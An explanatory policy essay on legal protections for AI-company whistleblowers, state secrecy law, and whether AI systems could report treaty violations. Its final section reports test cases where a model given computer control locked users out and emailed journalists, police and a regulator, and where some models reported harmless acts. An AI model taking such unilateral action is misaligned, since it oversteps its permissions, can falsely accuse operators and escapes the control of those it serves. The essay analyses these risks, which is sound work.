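In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. The case shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove whether the firing was retaliation, and think the uncertainty itself discourages others from speaking. SB 53's rule on proof would probably not help her, because her concerns were not about the kind of catastrophe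 the law describes.

EU law covers more people. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has expressly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The employer has to justify any dismissal that follows a report. People may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent. But the directive does not protect people who report dangers that are still legal, and it is of little use to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

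It is too early to say how much employees use either system. California's attorney general does not have to publish annual figures on reports until January 2027, and no count of reports to the AI Office appears to be public.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The standard already applies to most federal civil servants, but not to employees of private AI companies. The bill would not offer whistleblowers rewards as the SEC does. It has the support of 22 organisations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows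 for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. Its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the defence bill's future is uncertain too. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and since half the whistleblower bill's sponsors are Democrats, someone may well reintroduce it.

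Congress could also weaken existing whistleblower protections. A House proposal would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, and one sponsor's office says federal rules would replace California's frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft behind that proposal, since split into 11 bills, had its own whistleblower protections. If the override passed without them, employees in California could lose the protections they have.

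### When the employer is the state

These laws suit cases where a company does wrong and a government wants to hear about it. But when a state runs a covert programme, secrecy law may make it a crime for insiders to tell anyone who could act.

In the United States, private companies could do much of the work on a covert AI programme. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Employees who handle classified work sign a secrecy agreement with the government that normally binds them for life. OpenAI's exit agreement would have bound Kokotajlo in a similar way, but people who break the government's agreement can also go to prison. The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes people who give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, and courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public.

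Such an employee may take his concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress. This can work if officials have hidden the project from their own superiors. If the president and the committees have approved it, he cannot lawfully tell anyone outside, even if the project violates a treaty.

China's secrecy law covers science and technology as well as defence. People who have handled secrets face restrictions on where they may work and travel for a set period after leaving their posts, which makes it hard for them to defect. Giving state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases, so a researcher who exposed a hidden Chinese project would risk far more than a career or shares.

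The EU's broader rules also have gaps. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

Even an insider willing to take the risk would struggle to find someone suitable to tell. A nuclear engineer can write to the IAEA, which may follow up information from any source. The UN's scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, assesses research and cannot investigate states. An AI researcher would therefore have to go to a journalist or a foreign intelligence service, and his government could then portray him as a traitor.

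Governments might find it easier to add an exception to their secrecy laws for the narrow, confidential reports that Baker and colleagues propose than to accept a general right to disclose. Without such an exception, most people who used an anonymous hotline would be committing a crime.

### AI systems as informants

The suggestion by Baker and colleagues that AI systems could report treaty violations is plausible, because models have already reported wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic described an example in its May 2025 safety report on the Claude Opus 4 model. Testers placed the model in invented situations where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative. It frequently locked the users out or emailed journalists and the police. In one case it tried to alert the American medicines regulator to falsified clinical trials.

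Later that year, Anthropic tested what leads models from several developers to report an organisation. Some models did so even when the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea.

Even a very low rate of false alarms would cause trouble because models are run so often. If they wrongly reported their operators once in every million runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false reports. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered several billion runs.

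Another difficulty is that a model may confuse tests with reality. In Gemini's break-ins, the model at first treated a real company as the fictional one in its instructions. A model could make the opposite mistake and report a crime that testers had invented. It could also mistake a real violation for part of a test and ignore it, and a state could encourage that error by telling the model that everything it saw was a simulation.

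A state could leave the training in place and run the model in a building with no outside connection. The model could then communicate only with the people who run it, whereas the engineer who identified Iraq's calutrons could talk after he had left the country.

In the principles it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. The company's reasons are that the model's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

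Searching the work of AI systems, as Scher suggests, may be more useful than relying on the systems to report wrongdoing. Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in at the time, but OpenAI reconstructed it almost two months later from the records of its agent's work. Inspectors would still have to trust that the state had kept such records and handed over all of them.
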